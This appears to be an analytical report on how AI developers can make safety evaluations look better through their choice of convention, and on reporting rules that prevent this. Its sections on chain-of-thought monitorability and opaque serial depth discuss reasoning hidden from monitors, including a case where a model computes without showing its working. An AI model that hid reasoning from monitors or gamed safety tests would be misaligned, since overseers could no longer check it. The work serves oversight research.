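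Reporting results both with and without safeguards also creates a tradeoff. In an invented test, 600 of 1,000 attempts to extract dangerous help succeed without safeguards and 30 succeed with them, so the safeguards cut successes to a twentieth. If the developer had put little effort into testing the unguarded model and recorded only 150 successes, the model would look less dangerous, but the safeguards would seem to cut successes only to a fifth. *R-BED* recommends a cautious form of this ratio, which divides the upper bound on harm with the safeguard by the lower bound without it, under otherwise identical tests. At 95% confidence for each bound, the ratio rises from 5% to about 7%, and a higher confidence level would raise it further. The tradeoff discourages weak testing only when the developer relies on its safeguards, because a developer that claims its model is too weak to need any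 loses nothing by testing it badly.

Strict safeguards can also lower performance scores that a developer would like to advertise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, of which Fable is more heavily guarded and open to everyone. Anthropic writes that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable's cyber safeguards and expects them to keep blocking some harmless uses. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scores 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interrupt tasks unrelated to hacking. Buyers already compare such scores, so they notice this gap when they might not notice a refusal rate. The comparison stays fair as long as the developer says which version it tested, as Anthropic does throughout the card. A less careful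 company could report safety results from the guarded version and performance results from the other.

### Repeated attempts and whole curves

Some parameters can be set to flattering values without worsening another number. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind originally gave its model one attempt at each task in a test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15, then later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A high score on this test is a warning sign, so allowing fewer attempts is the flattering choice. Nothing else in the report has to get worse, and the test becomes cheaper to run.

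A jump of this size can happen without any change in the model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.15, making eight attempts instead of one raises the chance from 15% to 73%. DeepMind's score may not follow this formula exactly, but the formula shows how much the choice of *k* can matter.

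There are reasonable arguments for allowing different numbers of attempts (*k*). Several attempts suit a task whose answers are easy to check, such as writing a program that either runs or doesn't. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, extra attempts don't help the user, so a single attempt is more suitable. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it thought developers could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. Stein-Perlman agrees with that reasoning and criticises Anthropic and OpenAI for allowing only one attempt on AI research tasks.

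A developer can avoid arguments over *k*, the number of attempts allowed per task, by publishing the score for every *k* up to some maximum. In a hypothetical comparison, model A has a 15% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while model B always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. B looks more capable with one attempt, scoring 20% to A's 15%, but with ten attempts A reaches about 80% while B stays at 20%. The developer could make either model look safer by choosing *k*, but not if it had to publish the whole curve. This takes only modest extra work, because a hundred runs of each task are enough to estimate the score for every smaller *k*.

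Thresholds can be treated the same way. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful cases a detector catches against its false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. A hospital that needs answers about toxins and a school that doesn't could each read off the point that matters to it. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would still need a single point, but the regulator would then be the one choosing it.

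*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, covers part of this: average and maximum scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, the safeguards active during the test and results under alternative conditions. The average and maximum show that repeated attempts matter, but not how quickly the score rises with more attempts.

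The developer still chooses where the curve ends, and a curve that stops at ten attempts doesn't show what a determined attacker could do with ten thousand. Some choices, such as how thoroughly to test, can't be plotted at all. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from an earlier Claude model, while the testing organisation METR got 0.51 from the same model. On one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests, performance rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated the work with better methods. A receiver can find out how hard the developer tried only by having somebody else try too.

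## Can a metric be defined so that a favourable convention gains nothing?

A developer that reports one attempt per task instead of eight looks safer, and no other number in its report has to get worse. The report's receiver can sometimes prevent this by defining the metric so that the choice doesn't affect it. Researchers have worked this out in detail for online platforms that can show the same harmful post in several versions. It is harder for a newer metric of how much an AI model can reason without writing anything readable, because someone first has to decide what "readable" means.

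### Giving every version the worst score

Regulators in Britain and the EU increasingly judge online platforms by numerical scores, such as the average harmfulness of what a feed shows to children. A typical audit uses a classifier to score each post from 0 to 1. Classifiers are sensitive to wording, so two posts with the same meaning can score very differently. A platform can therefore improve its result by showing the lower-scoring version, without reducing the amount of harmful material children see.

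Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, propose a repair called the semantic envelope. The auditor publishes groups of posts that have the same meaning, known as semantic classes. Every post then takes the highest score that the classifier gave to any post in its class. If *m*(*u*) is the classifier's score for version *u*, the envelope score of version *v* is

Env(*v*) = the largest *m*(*u*) among all versions *u* in the same class as *v*.

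The reported metric is the average envelope score over everything the platform recommends. Swapping one version for another in the same class leaves this average unchanged, because both have the same score. Burnat and Davidson call this property manipulation invariance. The platform can lower the metric only by recommending less from the classes that score badly.

Their smallest example has one harmless post and one harmful post that exists in two versions. The platform passes the audit if its average score is at most 0.20.

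| | Direct scoring | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless post | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Harmful post, original version | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harmful post, altered version | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Largest share of harmful posts that passes | 100% | 12.5% |

Under direct scoring, the platform could fill the entire feed with the altered harmful post and report an average of 0.10. A feed with a harmful share *h* averages 0.9*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*) under the envelope, which stays at or below 0.20 only if *h* is at most 12.5%.

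The envelope also puts a ceiling on harm that holds whatever the platform decides to show. Let α be the lowest envelope score of any harmful class. Each harmful recommendation then contributes at least α to the total, so

harmful share ≤ reported metric / α.

In the example, the ceiling is 0.20/0.90, or about 22%. This is higher than the true maximum of 12.5% because it ignores what the harmless posts add to the average.

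Giving each class its average score would also stop the platform from gaining by swapping versions. Burnat and Davidson prefer the maximum because it never rates a post below the score the classifier gave it, and they prove that no lower scoring rule has both properties. They compared the three methods on an artificial catalogue of ten posts, with a platform that sought as much engagement as the audit limit of 0.20 allowed. Harmful posts made up 100% of the feed under direct scoring, 14.6% under class averages and 7.4% under class maximums.

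### The price of the envelope

The platform's engagement in that test fell from 0.820 under direct scoring to 0.672 under the envelope. Much of this drop is intended, since the lost engagement came from harmful posts. But the envelope also spreads the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly gives one version of a harmless joke a score of 0.8, every version of the joke gets at least 0.8. Larger classes make this worse, because adding a post to a class can raise its maximum score but never lower it.

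The method also depends heavily on the published classes. The auditor must decide which changes preserve meaning, for instance by asking people to rate pairs of posts and accepting pairs above some level of confidence. Burnat and Davidson build one class from HateCheck, a public test set for hate-speech detectors, by grouping four sentences that express hatred of women with different verbs. That case is easy, but in harder ones post A may mean roughly the same as B, and B roughly the same as C, while A and C differ in how harmful they are. Burnat and Davidson recommend publishing the longest such chain in each class and its weakest link.

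When some versions carry the wrong label, the ceiling needs an extra term:

harmful share ≤ reported metric / α + η,

where η is the largest share of the feed that could consist of wrongly labelled versions. An average error rate isn't good enough here, because the platform may happen to show, or choose to show, mostly the disputed posts. The auditor has to bound the error for each version separately. With α at 0.90, a limit of 0.20 and an error bound of 0.18, the ceiling rises from 22% to 40%.

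The confidence level for accepting pairs is itself a convention. A stricter level splits classes into smaller ones, which can lower the envelope scores but never raise them, and so makes the platform look better. But it can also lower α, which raises the ceiling. In a six-post example, raising the level from 0.70 to 0.90 split one harmful class in two, and α fell from 0.85 to 0.10. At an audit limit of 0.20, the ceiling rose from about 24% to 200%, too high to rule anything out. A platform that lobbied for narrow classes would weaken its own guarantee, provided that the auditor publishes the ceiling along with the score.

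The invariance result is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. It is still unclear whether real classes are clean enough, because Burnat and Davidson used only artificial scores and have not tried their labelling procedure with real annotators. They also leave out bargaining over the protocol and versions that nobody listed in advance. Within those limits, the idea would apply to AI testing. A developer could group the different phrasings of each dangerous request and count the whole group as a failure if the model complied with any of them, so the developer would gain nothing by choosing an easy phrasing.

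### Measuring reasoning that never appears as text

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use automated monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a "looped transformer", which runs part of the network several times before it produces the next piece of text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

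Outsiders could settle such disputes more easily if developers published a number for how much hidden reasoning a design permits. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes one. It treats the model as a circuit of small operations with at most two inputs each. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path, or how many steps must happen one after another even if unlimited operations can run side by side. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

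They then mark the points in the circuit that a person could read, such as each word in the chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the longest stretch of computation between readable points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit rules out a huge lookup table, which could be shallow while revealing little about how the model works. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is practically impossible, so published figures are upper bounds.

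An ordinary language model produces a readable token (a word or part of one) after each pass through its network. Its opaque depth is therefore the depth of one pass, however long it reasons. If the model instead fed its internal state back into itself for 1,000 passes without writing anything, its opaque depth would be 1,000 times as large.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives stricter rules for what counts as readable. Its version of the measure is NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. An output counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as prose or computer code. The developer must also not have added symbols that have no human-readable meaning, or trained the model to treat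 its words as a code for some other kind of data. A developer can apply these rules before training, using only the design and training plan.

For a standard model, the depth is roughly

*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width (how many values the model holds for each token), *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Google's small open model Gemma3-1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The two logarithms come to 11 and 15, so the depth is 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Doubling the number of layers would double it, while doubling the width would add only about 5%.

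Sheffield and colleagues also counted the operations in Gemma3-1B one by one and got 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had counted 4,490 in the same model by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator. None of these figures is a mistake. They differ because Redwood's rules allow more computation in a single operation, and because a careful person can merge steps that the calculator counts separately. But the highest figure is almost three times the lowest, so a developer could look much better than a rival by counting differently.

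### One model with two depths

The decision about what is readable can matter far more than the counting. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma writes a block of 256 tokens at once, then revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on a draft of the text and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the likely tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Only the draft is readable as it stands.

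*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the depth both ways and compares it with that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model of the same size.

| | Opaque serial depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, blend counted as readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, blend counted as unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

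The higher figure assumes the model makes all 48 revisions. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would lower the multiple to between seven and ten.

Engels and colleagues give three reasons for the lower figure. When they restricted the blend to tokens with a probability above 3%, the model still did as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. On 800 prompts from real users, more than 85% of the remaining tokens, even in the earliest revisions, matched or resembled words that ended up at or near the same position. Finally, DiffusionGemma's text was about as informative to automated monitors as Gemma 4's.

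Engels and colleagues concede that their argument for the lower depth is "not airtight", and their own results also give grounds for caution. Keeping the eight most likely tokens at each position preserved performance too, but left many tokens with no obvious connection to the final text. In one case study, they asked the model to continue a number sequence and replace certain 3s with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it, so part of the working never appeared in the answer. The monitoring tests mostly covered answers several blocks long, and between blocks DiffusionGemma works much like an ordinary model.

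Sheffield and colleagues class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because, under their rules, blends of tokens don't count as readable. They doubt that tools for interpreting internal states can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and they expect such tools to work less well on larger models.

The lower figure, 1.1, seems fair only for a version of the model that actually runs with the 3% filter and has a monitor that reads the filtered tokens. Ordinary DiffusionGemma passes on the full blend. Engels and colleagues point out that reading the tokens at every revision would make the monitor's input much longer and more expensive. A receiver could accept 1.1 from a developer that runs this filter and monitor, and require the higher figure from everyone else. Developers would then have to pay for the extra monitoring to use the favourable convention.

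### Making the comparison figure fall too

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) includes a safeguard against flattering ways of counting. A company would publish its method for calculating depth and use the same method on open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. If it rearranged its own model's circuit to get a lower figure, it would have to rearrange the open models' circuits in the same way. Ideally, it would report its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's.

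Suppose DeepMind's calculator gives a company's secret model a depth of 17,184, three times the 5,728 it gives Gemma3-1B. The company's engineers then merge steps by hand and reduce the figure to 13,470.

| | Secret model | Gemma3-1B | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator for both | 17,184 | 5,728 | 3.0 |
| Steps merged for the secret model only | 13,470 | 5,728 | 2.4 |
| Steps merged for both | 13,470 | 4,490 | 3.0 |

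Merging steps only for the secret model makes it look a fifth shallower. Under Redwood's rule, the comparison figure also falls, so the advantage disappears. The secret model is invented, but the cancellation is realistic for models with similar designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that the calculator overstated the depth of four Gemma 3 models by 27% to 29% relative to their hand counts, so the multiples were nearly the same with either method.

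The rule works less well when a convention affects only one of the two models. Counting DiffusionGemma's blends as readable divides its depth by 26 but doesn't change Gemma 4's depth, because Gemma 4 has no revisions to reinterpret.

The company could also gain by choosing a convenient model for comparison. Gemma 4 26B A4B has a depth of 21,235 on DeepMind's calculator, while Gemma 4 31B has a depth of 13,750. A model with a depth of 42,470 is twice as deep as the first and about three times as deep as the second. The receiver should therefore name the comparison model or require comparisons with several.

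In a public defence of Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's current frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. GPT-4's design is secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for either model. GPT-4 is also an old model to use for comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, and Pachocki's statement would still be true.

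A company might also report only its shallowest models. Redwood Research wants the figures to cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public one from six months earlier. It suggests that outsiders could verify the figures without seeing the designs, through employee interviews and a whistleblower channel.

### Publishing how far the circuit differs from the model

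Sheffield and colleagues allow the circuit to differ from the real model in minor ways, such as how it rounds numbers, but not in ways that "materially" change its behaviour. They exclude a shallower model that merely matches the original's benchmark scores. A developer still has some room to argue about what is material.

As an illustration, which goes beyond anything either group proposes, suppose that the developer could choose how closely the circuit must match the model but had to publish the mismatch. It would declare a tolerance ε, the largest share of test prompts on which the two may give different answers. *D*(ε) is the depth of the shallowest circuit within that tolerance. Raising ε can never increase *D*, because a circuit that is close enough at 1% is also close enough at 10%. An invented developer might face these options:

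| Prompts answered differently | Depth |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12,000 |
| 2% | 9,000 |
| 15% | 4,000 |

The developer could advertise a depth of 4,000, but would have to add that the circuit it analysed disagrees with its product on 15% of prompts. Most readers would conclude that the 4,000 describes a different system from the product.

The mismatch must also be hard to manipulate. Someone else should choose the prompts after the developer submits its circuit, and both systems should use the same random numbers, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. An average can also hide the most important cases, a weakness Burnat and Davidson also find in average agreement between annotators. A circuit that differs on only 0.1% of prompts might differ on exactly those where the model does something dangerous, so the developer should report the mismatch on dangerous tasks separately.

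For an ordinary model, Redwood's strict rule is simpler and probably better. A published mismatch would be more useful for DiffusionGemma, where the claim of low depth depends on a simplified, filtered version of the model. Engels and colleagues showed that this version gets similar scores, but two models can get the same score while answering different questions correctly.

### What depth leaves out

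Redwood's formula can also make a harmless design look worrying. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth to a flaw in their definition. The model repeatedly rescales small tables of numbers, which adds 12,200 steps over its 61 layers. Each rescaling involves only 16 numbers and nothing the model has learned, so the model could hardly use it to hide a plan. They would let a company argue for leaving such steps out, although every exception gives the company another choice to make in its own favour. They find Kimi-K3 harder to judge. Its attention mechanism makes it deeper than a standard model of its size, which they consider somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from extra layers.

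NLS depth can also miss real problems. If models in a group already reason at great depth in hidden states and then switch from exchanging text to exchanging those states, NLS depth may hardly change even though the group has become harder to oversee. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also reporting the total computation done without readable text in between. NLS depth also stays the same if a model's chain of thought gradually turns into gibberish during training, because Sheffield and colleagues wanted a figure that developers could work out beforehand.

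That last omission matters because training affects how much a monitor can learn. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Neither kind of training changes the NLS depth. In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests. A low depth is therefore weak evidence that a model is easy to monitor, but a sudden large increase would be a good reason to investigate.

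Redwood Research accordingly wants developers to report direct tests of monitorability as well, and to publish a policy on how they trade it off against performance. Davies and Bearman recommend five disclosures:

- access for qualified outsiders to the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the design
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithfully it reflects what the model actually computed
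- how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses
- how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

A check of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 found that none of the three had reported every item on the list, but each item had been reported by at least one of them.

The last item creates a useful tradeoff. A developer could exaggerate the value of its model's chain of thought by comparing against a poor monitor that sees only actions. But Davies and Bearman want the developer to publish that monitor's results too, so it would have to report a worse detection rate.

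Davies and Bearman deliberately don't prescribe how to run the tests, partly so that developers can adopt better methods and partly to leave less scope for gaming. A fixed test does encourage developers to train for it, but leaving the method open adds another declared parameter, and they find that differences in method make the three companies hard to compare. A developer that changes its method could be required to report the old and new results side by side for one release, which would show how much of any improvement came from the change.

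## What does preregistering the threshold add?

Reporting old and new results side by side shows how a change of method affected a score, but a developer can still wait for the results and then choose the threshold that suits it. Preregistration lets the developer choose any threshold, but requires it to choose before it knows which ones its system will pass.

Suppose the refund company can advertise "no failures above €10,000", which would bring in €1 million of business, or "no failures above €100,000", which would bring in €200,000. It thinks its agent has a 50% chance of passing the strict test and a 95% chance of passing the lenient one. If it chooses after testing, it can advertise the strictest threshold its agent passed, so it expects 0.50 × €1 million + 0.45 × €200,000 = €590,000. If it has to choose beforehand, it expects €500,000 from the strict threshold and €190,000 from the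 lenient one. It will probably choose the strict threshold and accept a 50% chance of having nothing to advertise.

A company with a worse agent would choose differently. If it thought its agent had a 10% chance of passing the strict test and an 80% chance of passing the lenient one, it would expect €100,000 from the strict test and €160,000 from the lenient one, so it would preregister the lenient threshold of €1 million. Customers can therefore learn something about the agent from the company's choice, but only if they pay more for the stricter claim. If "no serious failures" sells equally well at any threshold, both companies will preregister €1 million.

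### Twenty tests and one lucky result

A preregistered plan also fixes how many tests count. Suppose a developer tests whether a new safeguard reduces each of twenty kinds of harm, and it reduces none of them. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Without a plan, the developer could choose after seeing the results to publish only a false positive and report it as a success.

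If the developer declares all twenty tests, readers can correct for the number by dividing the significance level by twenty. Each test then has to reach 0.25%, and the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5%. This correction lowers statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A test with 80% power at the 5% level has only 41% at the 0.25% level, and would need about 90% more participants to get back to 80%. The developer can instead name one test as its main result and keep 80% power, but then it can't switch to another test after seeing the results.

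Correcting for multiple outcomes, like any stricter significance level, makes real effects harder to detect, which favours a developer that hopes to find none. In the invented trial with 50 novices in each group, correcting for twenty outcomes would raise the minimum detectable effect from 11.2 points to 15.5. The receiver should therefore require the correction only when a developer claims a benefit.

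### Why suspicion is not enough

*Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) treats preregistration as a problem in mechanism design. An analyst, such as a drug company, always wants approval, while a decision-maker, such as a regulator, wants to approve only drugs that work. The analyst can hide results but can't falsify them. The regulator can't demand every result because it doesn't know which ones exist, so the analyst can always say that a missing trial never took place.

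In their simplest example, the analyst has a 90% chance of being able to run an experiment at site A and a 50% chance at site B. The decision-maker wants at most a 5% chance of approving a useless product. The table shows how four rules perform if a product that works has a true effect of two standard errors at each site.

| Rule | Chance of approving a useless product | Chance of approving one that works |
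|---|---|---|
| Test whatever the analyst reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require results from both sites | 2.25% | 40% |
| Require site A and ignore site B | 4.5% | 57% |
| Let the analyst name its sites in advance, then require all of them | 4.75% | 72% |

If the decision-maker tests whatever the analyst reports, the 5% limit is broken, because an analyst with two results can submit the better one or pool them. Requiring results from both sites keeps within the limit, but many good products are then rejected for lack of data. With a preregistered plan, the decision-maker stays within the limit and approves nearly as many good products as when testing whatever is reported. These differences grow with the number of sites. With ten sites, a decision-maker who tests whatever is reported approves a useless product almost half the time, while one who requires all ten results approves fewer than 5% even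 of the products that work.

The plan helps because the analyst knows beforehand which sites it can use and the decision-maker doesn't. More generally, Kasy and Spiess prove that a decision rule is workable only if reporting more results never hurts the analyst and an honest plan is the analyst's best choice. The second condition also defines a proper scoring rule, a formula that rewards honest forecasts. The best procedure lets the analyst choose any test that respects the 5% limit, then assumes the worst about every result the analyst leaves out. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer name its safety tests in advance and count any missing result as a failure.

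Without a plan, assuming the worst about missing information can lead to a worse decision. Rosenthal (2026), in *Identification Design*, shows that a researcher can steer a cautious policymaker by leaving things out, even if everything disclosed is true. In one example, the full data give an average outcome of 0.25 without a treatment and 0.125 with it, so the policymaker should decline it. If the researcher omits the patients' background characteristics, the worst averages consistent with the remaining data are 0.05 without treatment and 0.10 with it, so the cautious policymaker chooses the treatment even though it is the worse option.

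A plan should also state what will follow from each result. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) advises economists to fix both the decision rule and the method of estimation before collecting data. Anthropic's preregistered threshold of two times uplift, which Claude Opus 4.5 missed by 0.03, is most useful if readers also know what the company would have done at 2.03. The receiver can also limit which rules are allowed, as the decision-maker does in Kasy and Spiess's model, and this would rule out the €1 million threshold.

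### Leaving room for surprises

Strict plans can do more harm than good. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, study a journal that publishes results above some cutoff, which tempts researchers whose results fall just below it to exaggerate. They find that the journal should raise the cutoff and publish results slightly below it with some probability. Researchers then gain little by exaggerating, although some still do. Eliminating all manipulation would mean publishing many results that nobody needs. Insisting on preregistered experiments can also be a mistake, because when experiments are costly, the journal has to publish too many dull results to persuade researchers to run them.

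This argument is stronger when disclosure is voluntary, because a developer that finds the plan too demanding may publish nothing. If a regulator makes testing a condition of release, the developer can't skip the test and still sell its product.

In *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, Sarfati and Vilfort (2025) propose a way to use unplanned results. The researcher states which data would have led to the extra analysis, then adjusts the statistics to account for readers seeing it only in those cases. Suppose a researcher reports an unplanned result only because it is significant at the 5% level, and it lies 2.1 standard errors from zero. By the usual calculation, chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme 3.6% of the time. But among chance results that pass the 5% threshold, 71% are at least this extreme, so the finding is very weak evidence. For a result four standard errors from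 zero, the adjusted figure is about 0.1%, so it would remain convincing.

The adjustment disappears when the reason has nothing to do with the data, such as the arrival of a better statistical method. When Sarfati and Vilfort reanalysed a study of sleep among the urban poor, the adjustment ranged from nothing to an economically meaningful change, depending on the reason they assumed. Researchers could misstate their reasons. Sarfati and Vilfort suggest that journals might agree on a default, such as treating unplanned findings as selected at the 5% level.

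### Does it work in practice?

The best evidence from economics favours detailed plans and gives little support to registration alone. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They looked for p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until its result is significant) by comparing the number of results that were just significant at the 5% level with the number that narrowly missed. The share that were just significant was almost the same for preregistered trials as for the others, and the difference of about two percentage points was not statistically significant.

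Of the 83 preregistered articles, 44 had a detailed analysis plan and 39 didn't. Among results close to the significance threshold, the share that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in articles with a plan. Journals also seemed to favour significant results less when there was a plan. A significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one if the trial had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely if it was registered without one.

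The researchers in these comparisons chose whether to write a plan, and careful researchers may be more likely to write one. The sample of 44 articles is also small. In a later version, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) call the study exploratory and warn that the association might not hold if journals made plans compulsory. That seems a real danger for AI, because a developer that has to file a plan can file a vague one. The American Economic Association's registry, which many of these researchers used, doesn't check plans for quality.

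### A preregistered test of AI safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six AI models on four safety benchmarks, giving 62,808 observations. It compared the models on their own with the same models inside three kinds of scaffold, which is software that might, for example, split a task into parts and give each to a separate copy of the model. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the researcher's own account, reports that three of the five preregistered predictions about the direction of effects were wrong. For example, the researcher predicted that using several agents would make models refuse more harmless requests, but they refused fewer. Without preregistration, the researcher could have quietly dropped these predictions.

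The most useful finding, that question format affects safety scores, was unplanned. One scaffold lowered safety scores by 7.3 percentage points, mostly because it dropped the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions. The researcher then gave models the same questions in both formats. On a test of social bias, the models answered safely 83% of the time with multiple choice and 99.2% of the time without it. To confirm the finding, the researcher preregistered a new experiment with 18 tests that could have refuted it. The finding passed 15 fully and three partly.

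The study also recalculated its results under 384 specifications, or combinations of reasonable analytic choices. The paper labels this comparison exploratory, although the researcher's summary lists it just before the word "Pre-registered". The primary comparison has 18 combinations, which vary the benchmarks and models included and the treatment of unreadable answers. They give 54 results across three scaffolds. Preregistering an analysis doesn't prevent calculation errors. A later correction to the margins of error changed 13 of the 54 results from insignificant to significant, and 11 of those showed a scaffold making models less safe.

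The format result shows a larger weakness in preregistration. Preregistering a choice is risky for a developer only if it doesn't know which way the choice will move the result. A developer that had read this study could preregister a bias test without multiple choice, expect about 16 extra points, and follow its plan exactly. To prevent this, the receiver would have to ask for results in both formats.

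A developer can also run an automated benchmark privately, see the result, and preregister the benchmark the next day. A drug trial with hundreds of volunteers is hard to repeat in secret. US law requires the sponsors of many drug trials to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, an event that leaves records. An AI benchmark has no such visible start, so an outside body would need to supply fresh questions after the developer had filed its plan.

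### Making secrecy narrow the claim

A developer may have good reason to withhold its test questions, since a test of bioweapons knowledge could itself help an attacker. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that the less a developer discloses, the less it may claim. Anyone submitting a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would list each safety claim and choose one of three levels of disclosure for its evidence.

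| Evidence | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|
| Public, with enough detail to rerun the test | Full empirical support |
| Open to a confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified support |
| Withheld even from confidential reviewers | Background only, with no claim that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release |

The penalty for keeping a test secret is that the developer can't publish the claim it most wants to make. The rule applies to honest developers too, but those with sensitive material can still use the confidential panel. Reviewers would check whether the chosen level suited the claim. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that if a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its evaluation, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests.

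The proposal covers conference papers, not the regulation of AI releases. Developers publish many of their most important safety claims in their own system cards, so they could ignore the rule unless regulators or large customers adopted it. It seems well worth adopting, since regulators and customers would only have to disregard claims that nobody outside the company can check.

### Thresholds that move

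A company's safety framework is a kind of preregistration, because it announces what the company will do if a model reaches a given level of danger, but the company can rewrite it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic published a new version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. On 22 May it announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. The new policy had weakened ASL-3's security requirements, which no longer covered theft of the model's weights by employees with access to systems that process them.

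Anthropic explained that stolen weights were not a large part of the risk from amateurs seeking weapons, and that the risk from AI that automates research didn't depend on theft. Both points are debatable, because a stolen model could spread to people who would misuse it or race ahead with it. The timing is harder to defend, because outsiders had eight days to react. They also couldn't tell how many employees the exception covered or whether Anthropic's security had met the old standard, though it may have. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that Anthropic was still unsure at release whether the model had reached the level that required ASL-3.

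Some frameworks let developers loosen their own commitments. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's first version, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. The October 2024 version introduced the much broader exception that Stelling and colleagues noted, which applies when rivals are less protected. OpenAI added a clause with more conditions in April 2025. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's position, judge that total risk won't rise meaningfully, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

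Drug-trial guidance gives some support for writing exceptions in advance. *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (2019) cites international guidance that researchers should explain beforehand how preliminary results might change their analysis. But under the competitor clauses, the company decides whether the trigger has occurred, often with little information about its rival's safeguards. The reasoning behind these clauses also fails for some risks. Williams and colleagues point out that if one poorly protected model carries a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double that risk. Small concessions also add up. If each of ten successive changes raises total risk by 5%, which might not seem "meaningful", the risk ends up 63% higher.

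### Telling learning from convenience

Companies need to be able to revise their thresholds. They wrote the first ones with little experience of dangerous models, and a company that discovers a precaution is useless should be able to drop it. Voluntary frameworks are also meant to let each company use its own judgement. A ban on revisions might lead companies to write vague commitments from the start. But the written justifications that California and New York require for material changes won't show whether a company has learned something or is late for a launch, because it can publish the same explanation in either case.

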